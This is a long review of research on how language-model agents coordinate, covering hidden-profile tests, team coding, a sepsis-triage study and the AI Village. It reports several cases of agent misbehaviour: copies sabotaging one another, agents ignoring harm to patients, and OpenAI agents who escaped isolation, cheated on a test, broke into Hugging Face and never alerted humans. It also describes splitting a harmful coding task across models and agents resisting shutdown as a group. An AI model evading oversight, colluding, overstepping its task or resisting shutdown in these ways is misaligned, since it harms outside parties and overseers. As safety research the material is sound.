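### Eighty agents and one game

Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, whose parts have to fit together. Some groups were simply told to form teams, some were given a list of teams to form, and some had a chief executive who assigned the work. The instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and speeds that did not suit people.

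The models nevertheless coordinated in different ways. Claude models come in grades, with Mythos above Opus and Opus above Sonnet, and higher numbers mark newer versions. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few made it into the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest model in this test, worked on one another's files and still got most of their changes accepted.

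Keeping to separate files is a reasonable way for agents to avoid conflict, but it requires less social ability than working together on the same file. Either approach could produce a high acceptance rate. The finished games don't show which approach is better, because none of them was good.

### Four agents that each know something different

Suppose four agents must choose between two sites for a new charging station. All four know three advantages of site A. Each also knows one advantage of site B that the others don't. If all the advantages count equally, each agent prefers A, by three advantages to one. Together, though, they know four advantages of B. If three agents share what they know and the fourth keeps quiet, those three see a tie.

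This is a *hidden profile*, a type of task introduced by the psychologists Stasser and Titus in 1985. *Consilience* (2026) cites a combined analysis of many such studies, in which human groups spent much more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew, and were less likely to choose correctly than groups whose members all had the full information. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) explains why the design is useful for testing language models. A single agent with all the facts can solve each task, so when a group fails, the cause is probably how its members interact.

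In Anthropic's version, four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted between two options. Each model played 400 times. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time. Groups of every other model were right between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance, because the facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option.

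To do well, an agent must recognise that its private fact matters, and the others must believe what it reports. But agents can't simply trust everyone, as another of Anthropic's experiments shows. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent had no warning of this, but the scouts' reports overlapped enough to expose the lies. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

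A model that was simply more suspicious would do better with the lying scout but worse with the hidden profile. Mythos 5 did well at both, so it was probably better at judging whom to believe.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic also asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The agents did not know about each other at first. Each model had 120 runs of up to four hours.

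Agents of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work and disguise their own. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and others when all three accepted a truce. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent locking the others out or were still unsettled when time ran out.

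The agents that made peace had usually realised that the others were following different orders and were not hostile. Many left apologies in the shared files, removed their harmful programs and asked for a human to step in. But the 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because the truces include some runs in which one agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done.

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see whose version of the program performed best. The agent programming in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and gave up their versions. This was impressive cooperation, but the losers also abandoned what their users had asked for, when they could have asked a human to decide.

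Anthropic suspects that successful coordination has two components. The first is consistently considering what other agents think and how they will react, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do. This is close to what Castelfranchi calls "weak social action". The second is the judgement to stop and consult a human when orders conflict or are unclear. The usual definitions of social ability omit the second because it concerns an agent's attitude to its own instructions.

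Anthropic adds that every model it tested understands, in the abstract, that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus may be wrong. The models tend not to act on this knowledge unless prompted. A written test of social knowledge would therefore overestimate how well they work in groups.

### An agent each, or one for everybody

Users' wishes are more often partly incompatible, as when several people want the same appointment. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a team of agents, each serving one user, with a single coordinator serving all the users. It used 77 scenarios in four settings, usually running each scenario 20 times. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers wanted their changes merged before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at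 a fully booked clinic, so each booking meant moving someone else's.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget:** share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| **Merging code:** share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| **Clinic:** urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

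The agents in these teams could message each other. Without messages, teams that shared a computing budget reached only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user made a special request, and the coordinator fulfilled it about twice as often as the team.

The coordinator sees every request and does not need to communicate, so even perfectly sociable agents who divided up the information would be at some disadvantage. But Paliskara and colleagues also found specific faults in the teams' behaviour.

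With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that took any action fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back another user's job without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Considerate agents can therefore leave the group worse off if nobody else decides which jobs should go first.

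The personal assistants' main problem was timing. In at least 94% of completed team runs, the agent that placed the order was sent the special request, but the message reached it before it ordered in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran the Claude teams' failed runs with a check that stopped agents from ordering while they had unread messages. Opus 5 teams fulfilled the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% in reruns without the check. Letting only a team leader place the order barely helped, with a success rate of 47%.

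In the clinic, a message channel could even lower the success rate. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without one and 69.5% with one. Agents without the channel could still read the shared calendar and patient notes, so they could coordinate by stigmergy.

Better instructions helped the clinic teams more than messages did. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients the same day instead of offering alternatives, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, though the coordinator did not have these instructions and might have improved too. The agents evidently could do the job, but often failed to without the instructions.

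### When safety is everyone's job

Agents can share a goal without any of them taking responsibility for it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs, a single agent built the program. In others, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all based on the same model.

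The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and saving money.

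With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

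Srinivasan and colleagues suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They used another language model to check the transcripts for three things: whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Some agents saw the harm and ignored it, or said that fixing it was another agent's job.

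Across all five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams' programs did. Among runs that matched on testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was 4 points, so these behaviours account for 84% of the gap. In the news task they account for only 16%, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis gap but a weak one for the news gap. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so even the sepsis result does not prove that they caused the gap.

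They did assign the remedies at random. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the ordinary team's safety score. That score is the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| One programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| A written safety specification from the manager | +15.2 | +5.3 |
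| Both the responsible programmer and the specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The combination helped most reliably, though it did not fully close the gap in the news task. Group chat raised the score in the sepsis task by 54 points with Mythos Preview but slightly lowered it with Opus 4.6. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

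Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not close the gap either. This recalls the five spotters, each of which could find the crate but had some reason to leave the search to the others. Making one programmer responsible and letting it change any file worked much better. This remedy divides the team's duties more clearly without requiring any agent to understand the others better.

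The agents' reluctance to interfere is also partly sensible, since developers train them to follow instructions closely and a programmer that rewrote everybody's files could do harm. Huang and colleagues found that teams with assigned roles did worst when their instructions were moderately ambiguous. The agents could follow clear instructions and adapted when instructions were very vague, but when instructions were partial, their attempts to adapt clashed with their roles.

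### Is teamwork a separate skill?

*CooperBench* (2026) found that pairs of coding agents, each adding a different feature to the same program, succeeded 30% less often on average than one agent adding both. It calls for research on "social intelligence" as distinct from individual ability. But a gap like this may show only that the job is harder for two agents than for one. To show that teamwork is a separate skill, researchers need to find models that perform equally well alone but differ in how well they work together.

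The hidden-profile experiment comes closest to this. All the models scored nearly perfectly alone, yet their groups' scores ranged from 17% to 85%. However, the single-agent test may have been too easy to reveal differences in reasoning, and Mythos 5 probably also reasons better than the others.

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave 32 models a maze to solve, first alone and then with a copy of themselves. Each agent in a pair saw only half the maze, and both had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs, including many that had solved the maze easily alone. OpenAI's o3 opened by explaining how it would number the squares and where it thought the start was. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which could also solve mazes alone, didn't explain its numbering and did much worse in pairs. If one agent means row 1, column 2 and the other reads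 column 1, row 2, they will disagree about where the walls are.

In a different test, o3 cooperated poorly. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model complete tasks that required pieces of information held by the others. Agents lost nothing by sending a piece, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. The o3 groups completed 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked, shared and submitted, while groups of the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. When the researchers automated the answers to requests, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and use it. When they instead automated the requests and left o3 only to answer them, it reached 15%.

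The difference between o3's two results may come from how much the agents need each other. Neither agent can finish the maze without the other, whereas an agent that helps in the information exchange gets nothing for itself. Yadav and colleagues found that a small bonus for sharing improved the results of models that had been withholding information. If this explanation is right, an agent's ability to make itself understood is separate from its willingness to help, and a single score for social ability would not distinguish the two.

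The evidence that the agents were unwilling to cooperate has a weak point. o3-mini answered 95% of requests in ordinary runs, but its score fell from 50% to 17% when the system made the requests automatically, which should have made the work easier. Perhaps the agents coped badly with so many requests, in which case the test measures more than willingness.

Yadav and colleagues also report almost no correlation (0.16) between a model's general capability and its group's result. With only eight models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which is too wide to show whether the two are related. Single cases do not settle this either. InternVL3.5, for example, did well alone in the simulated physical tasks of *MECoBench* (2026) but struggled to cooperate.

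*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) suggests a better method. It estimated how well people solve problems alone and with an AI system, and found a correlation of 0.64 between the two abilities, which means they overlap a good deal but are not the same. A similar analysis of language models would need many models and several tests of each ability.

### Do newer models have more of it?

In Anthropic's tests, newer models mostly did better. Mythos 5 did by far the best in the hidden-profile groups and the conflicts, Sonnet 5 was best at sharing code, and newer models were better at dealing with a lying scout. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models tended to do better in pairs, with some exceptions. These skills seem to improve with general capability, though unevenly. Anthropic warns that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better coordinated, and can use force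 sooner.

The safety experiments show no such trend. Mythos Preview, the most capable model that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, had the largest safety gap between team and single agent on the sepsis program and the smallest on the news recommender, where using a team caused almost no loss of safety. Someone who had tested it only on the news recommender would have badly underestimated the loss on the sepsis program.

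The answer also depends on whether we measure a team's result or how much it loses by working as a team. With the shared computing budget, Opus 5 teams reached 30% of the best possible value and Sonnet 5 teams reached 12%. But Opus 5 teams scored 34 percentage points below their own coordinator, while Sonnet 5 teams scored only 20 points below theirs. A stronger model raises the coordinator's score as well as the team's, so the gap can widen even as the team improves.

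## Do agents organise themselves when nobody asks them to?

Researchers had put together every team in those experiments. In 2026, it became possible to observe many language-model agents that nobody had formed into a team. On Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents, they wrote a great deal but hardly influenced one another. On a hidden message board at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents divided up work, followed coordinators and sometimes risked their own tasks for the group.

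### Twelve days on Moltbook

People register their AI agents on Moltbook, a forum where the agents post, comment and vote in sub-forums on particular topics. About 2.6 million agents were registered when Li and colleagues published their study in February 2026, but far fewer were active. The study covers the forum's first twelve days, in which 38,830 agents wrote 290,251 posts. Three accounts wrote a quarter of the 1.8 million comments.

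Li and colleagues looked for socialization, a change in an agent's behaviour through sustained contact with other agents. They examined the forum as a whole, then individual agents, and finally whether any leaders or shared opinions had emerged. They compared posts using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things. The similarity between two posts is close to 1 if they are on the same subject and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

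The forum soon settled on a stable mix of subjects, and the average of all the posts written in one day became almost identical to the next day's. But individual posts remained quite different from one another, and new phrases kept replacing old ones.

The most direct test of individual agents concerned comments. Suppose an agent that usually writes about gardening comments on a post about chess. Li and colleagues took a set of the agent's own posts from before the comment and another from after it, for example 20 of each, and calculated

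influence = *S*(after) − *S*(before),

where *S* is the average similarity between the agent's posts and the post about chess. If *S* is 0.10 before and 0.16 after, the influence is 0.06, so the agent has moved towards chess. But perhaps the whole forum was becoming interested in chess. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. If those also gave about 0.06, the comment probably made no difference.

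The real values centred on zero and largely overlapped with the random ones. Votes had no visible effect either. Li and colleagues divided each agent's posts into groups of, say, ten, and checked whether each group was closer to the previous group's most popular posts and further from its least popular ones. The agents did no better with the real votes than with randomly shuffled ones.

No lasting leaders emerged. Fewer than ten agents stood out each day for the attention they received, and the group changed from day to day. Li and colleagues also posted 45 requests for the names of influential users or notable posts. Thirty got no reply, and only one got answers that referred to real accounts or posts.

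Similarity of subject is a poor measure of influence, though. An agent could accept an argument about chess and go back to writing about gardening, and the program may rate two posts as similar even when they take opposite sides. Li and colleagues themselves noticed thousands of posts in which agents took up minting a kind of cryptocurrency, and concluded that agents can coordinate quickly when they have an incentive. They also removed any post that appeared more than 1,000 times without changes, which gets rid of spam but may also remove the clearest cases of copying.

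Li and colleagues treat Moltbook as a society without people, but the agents have human owners who set them up and can write their instructions. An agent instructed to write about gardening should keep writing about gardening after it reads about chess. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent's topics come from its model or its initial instructions, so what they call "inertia" may partly be agents following their instructions.

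The average author wrote only seven or eight posts, so a test that needs 20 posts on each side of a comment can include only unusually active agents. The results also don't cover the forum's later months. They are still good evidence that contact alone did not quickly change what active agents wrote about. Five months later, another group of agents formed several customs in less than a week, so twelve days can be long enough for customs to form.

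### From one request to 1,200 agents

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of their hacking skills. It meant to isolate them from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages, tried to cheat on the test, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how these agents organised themselves. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

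The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked whether anyone had an idea. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Part of this growth occurred because OpenAI started more agents on 10 and 11 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

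This was not the only such board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a note that an agent left for others during training as early as May. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents posted a further 18,000 messages on a German wiki over six weeks, under 3,700 names they had given themselves, though there may have been fewer agents than names.

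### Orders, holds and vetoes

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The successor became an important coordinator. It divided the work into projects and assigned them to particular agents, which often passed parts on to others.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. These rough figures suggest that the agent was influential but did not run the board, since other agents sent most of the assignments.

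The agents also developed rules for managing what they shared. An agent could declare itself the owner of a file, tell the others to HOLD while it worked, or VETO a plan. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to use it, because only the owner was supposed to replace the file. It recalled that another agent had once waited a while before stepping in, so it announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. Tambe had to write the rules his helicopter pilots used to replace a missing teammate, whereas these agents developed their own rules as they worked.

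Other customs spread by imitation. When the board became crowded, one agent created a mailbox and asked the others to leave messages there. An earlier agent had tried the same thing, but nobody used its mailbox. This time other agents copied the idea, and one of them called it a new convention. A comparison of subjects on Moltbook would probably have missed this kind of influence.

The rules often failed. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD, and suspected the culprit was reckless or malicious. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that was blocking a shared queue and had "ignored our pause requests". After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove who wrote each message. At least one agent then seems to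 have acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

### Recruiters and volunteers

Gizmodo quotes Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, as surprised by "the degree of altruism between these agents". The clearest examples are experiments that an agent ran even though they could ruin its own task. Some information about the scoring could come only from an agent about to finish, which would no longer be running when the others received it.

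The coordinator made some agents recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to take part. Many recruits also believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they should not have seen. One such agent still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its chance. After others urged it to go ahead, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

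Another agent promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. A second agent asked it to honour its commitment and argued that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent did not want to waste its remaining budget, but decided that fairness required it to keep its word. Wijk and colleagues are not certain that it kept it. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, the recruiter was appealing to a social commitment, and the appeal seems to have influenced the agent even though it had little to fear from breaking its promise.

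Some agents put their own task first. The agent that proposed one kind of experiment prepared to run it, then cancelled minutes before finishing because it considered the risk too high. When a volunteer for a different experiment never came back, other agents told everyone not to repeat it.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scoring or access to it, and 89 wanted a solution to their task or records of other attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. Most of these agents therefore had a reason of their own to join.

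Their behaviour on the board is harder to explain by self-interest. Agents usually shared discoveries even when this brought them no clear benefit, and they rarely traded favours explicitly. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents leaving the work to others, which the five spotters in the warehouse had some reason to do.

### Who read the transcripts?

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of them. These AI readers made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that the resulting summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the group was. They also could not rule out that the AI readers deliberately deceived them, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

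OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and removed some details from the report. It also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so many of the thoughts in the report are paraphrased. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the interpretation of any single exchange because they depend less on an AI reader's judgement.

It is also unclear how much the organisation helped. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring would check how they had found their answers, and they spent days looking for a way round this check. Many of them already had answers that would have passed, and OpenAI notes that all this work did not improve their scores.

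### Why risk your own task?

The agents themselves used some of the words in this story, such as "sacrifice", but this does not show that they felt anything. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a dispute that began when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the groups of agents "civilizations". Critics replied that such language distracts from OpenAI's responsibility, though the agents' behaviour still needs explaining.

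The sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. By taking part, the agent gives up 0.02 expected passes, and the others gain 3 in total. It should take part even if it values another agent's pass only 1% as much as its own, because 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, which is more than 0.02. This is Hamilton's rule with concern for others in place of relatedness. But an agent that cared only about its own task would have kept its 2% chance, so the volunteers seem to have cared at least a little about the others.

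i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. The agents may have given in to pressure, because their training makes them agreeable. They may have imitated the many human texts about solidarity and self-sacrifice. Or their training may have rewarded them for a group's success.

Pressure from other agents explains some cases well. The agent with the large budget changed its mind after others urged it to. OpenAI describes another that objected to doing unauthorised harm, then went ahead once a fellow agent had written GO and set a six-minute deadline. One agent followed its peers' example, admitting that the attack was outside its task but reasoning, "peers doing it. We should continue." But pressure does not explain why some agents took up risky experiments soon after reading about them, reasoning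 that this would be altruistic because they would never see the results. Other agents did not give in and left the board because they considered the attack unethical.

Human texts probably supplied some of the vocabulary, such as "permadeath", a term from video games. But all large language models learn from such texts, including o3, and in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues o3 often failed to send its copies the information they needed. The texts alone therefore cannot explain why these agents were so helpful. *Liquid intelligence* raises another difficulty, which is that if the agents were altruistic by nature, they should also have cooperated with the people running the company. Only a handful of agents considered alerting a human, and none did, though some believed they had no way to reach one.

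An explanation based on training fits more of the facts. OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In some of its training, OpenAI lets a model start further agents, delegate tasks to them and exchange messages with them through an official tool. A model trained this way has practised both giving and carrying out assignments, which would help explain why so many agents accepted orders from a stranger. OpenAI also found that, in rare cases, agents in training had improvised their own channels when the tool was switched off, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

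Group rewards could also produce the self-sacrifice. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* points out that if training adds up all the agents' rewards, each agent does best by maximising the total, whatever happens to its own score. In the example above, such an agent would count the others' 3 expected passes as fully as its own 0.02. It is uncertain whether OpenAI's training pooled rewards this way. Researchers could test this explanation directly by training two versions of the model, one with group tasks and one without, and giving both the same opportunity to help.

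The agents' similarity may have made cooperation easier, but it cannot have been enough, because Anthropic's agents were also copies of one another and they all defected at once in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some readiness to protect other agents may exist outside OpenAI. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) describes a study from two Californian universities in which agents tried to save other bots from deletion, although nobody had told them to and it conflicted with their assigned task.

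### Twenty-seven agents in a village

In the AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, people choose the goal and let the agents decide how to pursue it together. The agents have a group chat, email, shared documents and memory files, and most goals last one to three weeks. The project began with four agents running for two hours a day and now has 27 running for eight. Kozobarich describes the project from an outside observer's point of view in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

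The Village agents influence each other readily, and often for the worse. When they could ask people to do things in the physical world, one proposed a scavenger hunt. The others praised the idea and added time capsules, environmental sensors, QR codes and activities across 24 time zones. Within five minutes they had a plan too big to carry out. Each addition made sense given the one before, but none of them checked whether the whole plan was still feasible. Agents also tend to stop working when another says it is finishing for the day.

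They also treat agreement as evidence. In one game, any agent could secretly become a saboteur for the day and try to hide a reference to an egg in the group's code. An agent based on a DeepSeek model decided that the uneven spacing in GPT-5's code was a secret message about eggs. There was no message, but the group voted GPT-5 out. The agents also voted out a member that had a technical fault. When a human administrator explained the fault, they let the vote stand, and one agent recorded in its memory that the member had lied.

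The agents write histories, guides for newcomers and lists of lessons but rarely reread them, so they have to relearn the same lessons. Kozobarich calls the Village a field site, not a controlled experiment, and her examples do not show how common these problems are.

### What was different?

| | Moltbook | OpenAI's board | AI Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared goal or obstacle** | None for the whole forum | A test that many agents thought they could not pass honestly | A goal chosen by people |
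| **Need for one another** | Little | Strong for some experiments | Depends on the goal |
| **Use of shared records** | Little sign of it | Frequent | Rare |
| **Common place to write** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three groups had a shared place to write, so that cannot explain the difference, though the agents at OpenAI could not have organised themselves without one. A shared obstacle is a more likely explanation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these 22% of tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a task the models had solved before. The obstacle may have worked indirectly, however, because an agent with an impossible task keeps searching for longer, and OpenAI found that agents that reasoned more were more likely to find the board.

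The agents at OpenAI also depended on one another, in that some could reach their goals only if others acted. An agent that wanted to know what happened after a task ended had to learn it from one that had finished. On Moltbook, by contrast, no agent needs another's help to write its next post. Much of the dependence at OpenAI existed only in the agents' beliefs, since they thought they needed help to get past a check that did not exist. Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory allows for this, because it holds that agents act on the dependence they believe in.

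Agents in all three groups could keep or leave records, but having this memory mattered less than whether agents used what others had recorded. The file the founder left at OpenAI saved its successor from repeating some work, while the Village's guides for newcomers mostly went unread. Kozobarich describes similar results from TerraLingua, a simulated world in which agents could leave written records for their successors. Information lasted when later agents read and reworked these records, and producing more of them did not help.

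The contrast between Moltbook and OpenAI's board may come partly from the studies' methods. Li and colleagues averaged over thousands of agents, while Wijk and colleagues looked for revealing cases among agents that had already joined a board. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that took OpenAI's test never joined the board, so an average over all of them might also have shown little influence. Someone who searched Moltbook for borrowed habits instead of similar subjects might also find some.

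## What depends on the choice of definition?

A researcher who thinks sociability means changing through contact would run a study like that of Li and colleagues, who measured whether agents on Moltbook changed their subjects after contact. One who thinks it means having roles and rules would instead trace who gave orders and who followed them, as Wijk and colleagues did on OpenAI's board.

A definition of sociability yields predictions only when combined with an assumption, either that agents must be sociable to act together or that more sociable agents act together better. With either assumption, each of five families of definition yields a prediction about how a group will act, and there is a reported case against each prediction.

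| Basis of the definition | What a tester measures | What to expect of a group | A case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Communication** | Whether the agent exchanges messages in a shared format, and when it asks and answers | Agents act together when they have a channel and stop when they lose it | Pricing agents without a channel matched prices to the penny |
| **Mental states** | Whether the agent works out what others believe and want, and acts on it | Agents that cannot do this get no joint work done | Robots that could not tell each other from objects pushed a heavy box to its target |
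| **Membership** | Whether the agent knows the group's rules and its own role, and keeps to them | Well-behaved members make a group that works well | Programmers that kept to their own parts built a program that missed more sepsis cases than a single agent's |
| **Change through contact** | The agent's behaviour before and after contact, against a comparison without contact | Agents that contact does not change never become a group | Kilobots running a fixed program completed the shape in every trial |
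| **Relations alone** | Who deals with whom, and what pattern results | The same arrangement gives much the same result with any agents | Groups of four chose correctly 85% of the time with one model and 17% with another |

### Petrol prices and ambulances

A tester applies a definition based on communication by reading the message log. This takes little effort, leaves little room for disagreement, and sometimes gives the right answer. Messages helped the Opus 5 teams that shared a computing budget, but not those in the clinic.

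German petrol stations are a harder case. From 2017, many of them let software set their prices using past prices, information about competitors and the weather. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) cite an investigation that found the software raised margins by 28% where two stations shared a market, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. They take this as strong evidence that the programs adapted to one another and colluded. The programs worked from market data, so an inspector who read only messages would have found nothing wrong.

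If a defender counts a posted price as a message, then any station with a price sign has social ability, and the tester's log has to include everything one agent does that another can see. The definition is then based on relations. I expect most regulators to prefer the narrow version, which misses the petrol stations, because they can check it.

A definition based on membership calls for a different test, in which the tester gives the agent a group's rules and checks whether it behaves as a good member would. In an experiment that shows what can go wrong, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. When the two models shared a simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models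 without the special training.

Each trained driver would have passed a test of membership in its own country, but the untrained drivers, which had learned neither country's rules in particular, did much better together. The trained drivers belonged to different societies, so there was no reason to expect them to cooperate, but this means that a pass holds for only one group. Someone who tests an agent for use on the internet cannot know which group it will meet, and this was the situation that worried Jennings. The sepsis programmers did belong to the same group, and keeping to their roles in it was part of the trouble.

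### Testing one agent or many

Developers mostly test models one at a time. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues that shows what such testing can miss. Claude 3 Opus could write complex software but refused harmful requests. A Llama 2 model with its safeguards broken would agree to almost anything but lacked the skill. Working alone, the models produced the vulnerable code that the researchers wanted less than 3% of the time. The success rate was 43% when the researchers divided the task between the models, which meant that neither model needed any social ability.

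In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to break a spying campaign into harmless-looking pieces, which other copies of Claude then carried out. Anderson uses this case in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, to argue that the safety of individual agents often fails to carry over to the group. He cites a proof-of-concept by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond in which agents that each accept correction from people form a group that does not. For example, two robots might each stop when someone presses their button, but also restart any neighbour that has stalled. Each would pass a shutdown test alone, but together they would be very hard to switch off.

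Tests of single agents can still be useful. De Marzo and colleagues forecast the behavior of whole groups from one agent, and their method works when the tester knows which situations the agent will meet. It would not have helped much with OpenAI's agents, because nobody would have thought to show them a message board they were not supposed to have.

Developers have adopted few group tests. Anderson looked at system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Apart from some basic group tests in the card for Claude Opus 5, he found only Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending businesses.

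Huang and colleagues simulate 15 ways in which a group can go wrong, from price fixing to instructions that change meaning as agents pass them along. They keep the agents' roles and goals fixed and vary only how the agents interact, so any difference in the result must come from the interaction. *Colosseum* (2026) audits groups that are supposed to cooperate for everyone's benefit. It uses a number, λ, which is 0 when some of the agents serve the whole group and positive when they favour themselves as a coalition. If the designer specified a λ of 0 but the agents' behaviour corresponds to a positive λ, the agents have colluded without anyone prompting them to.

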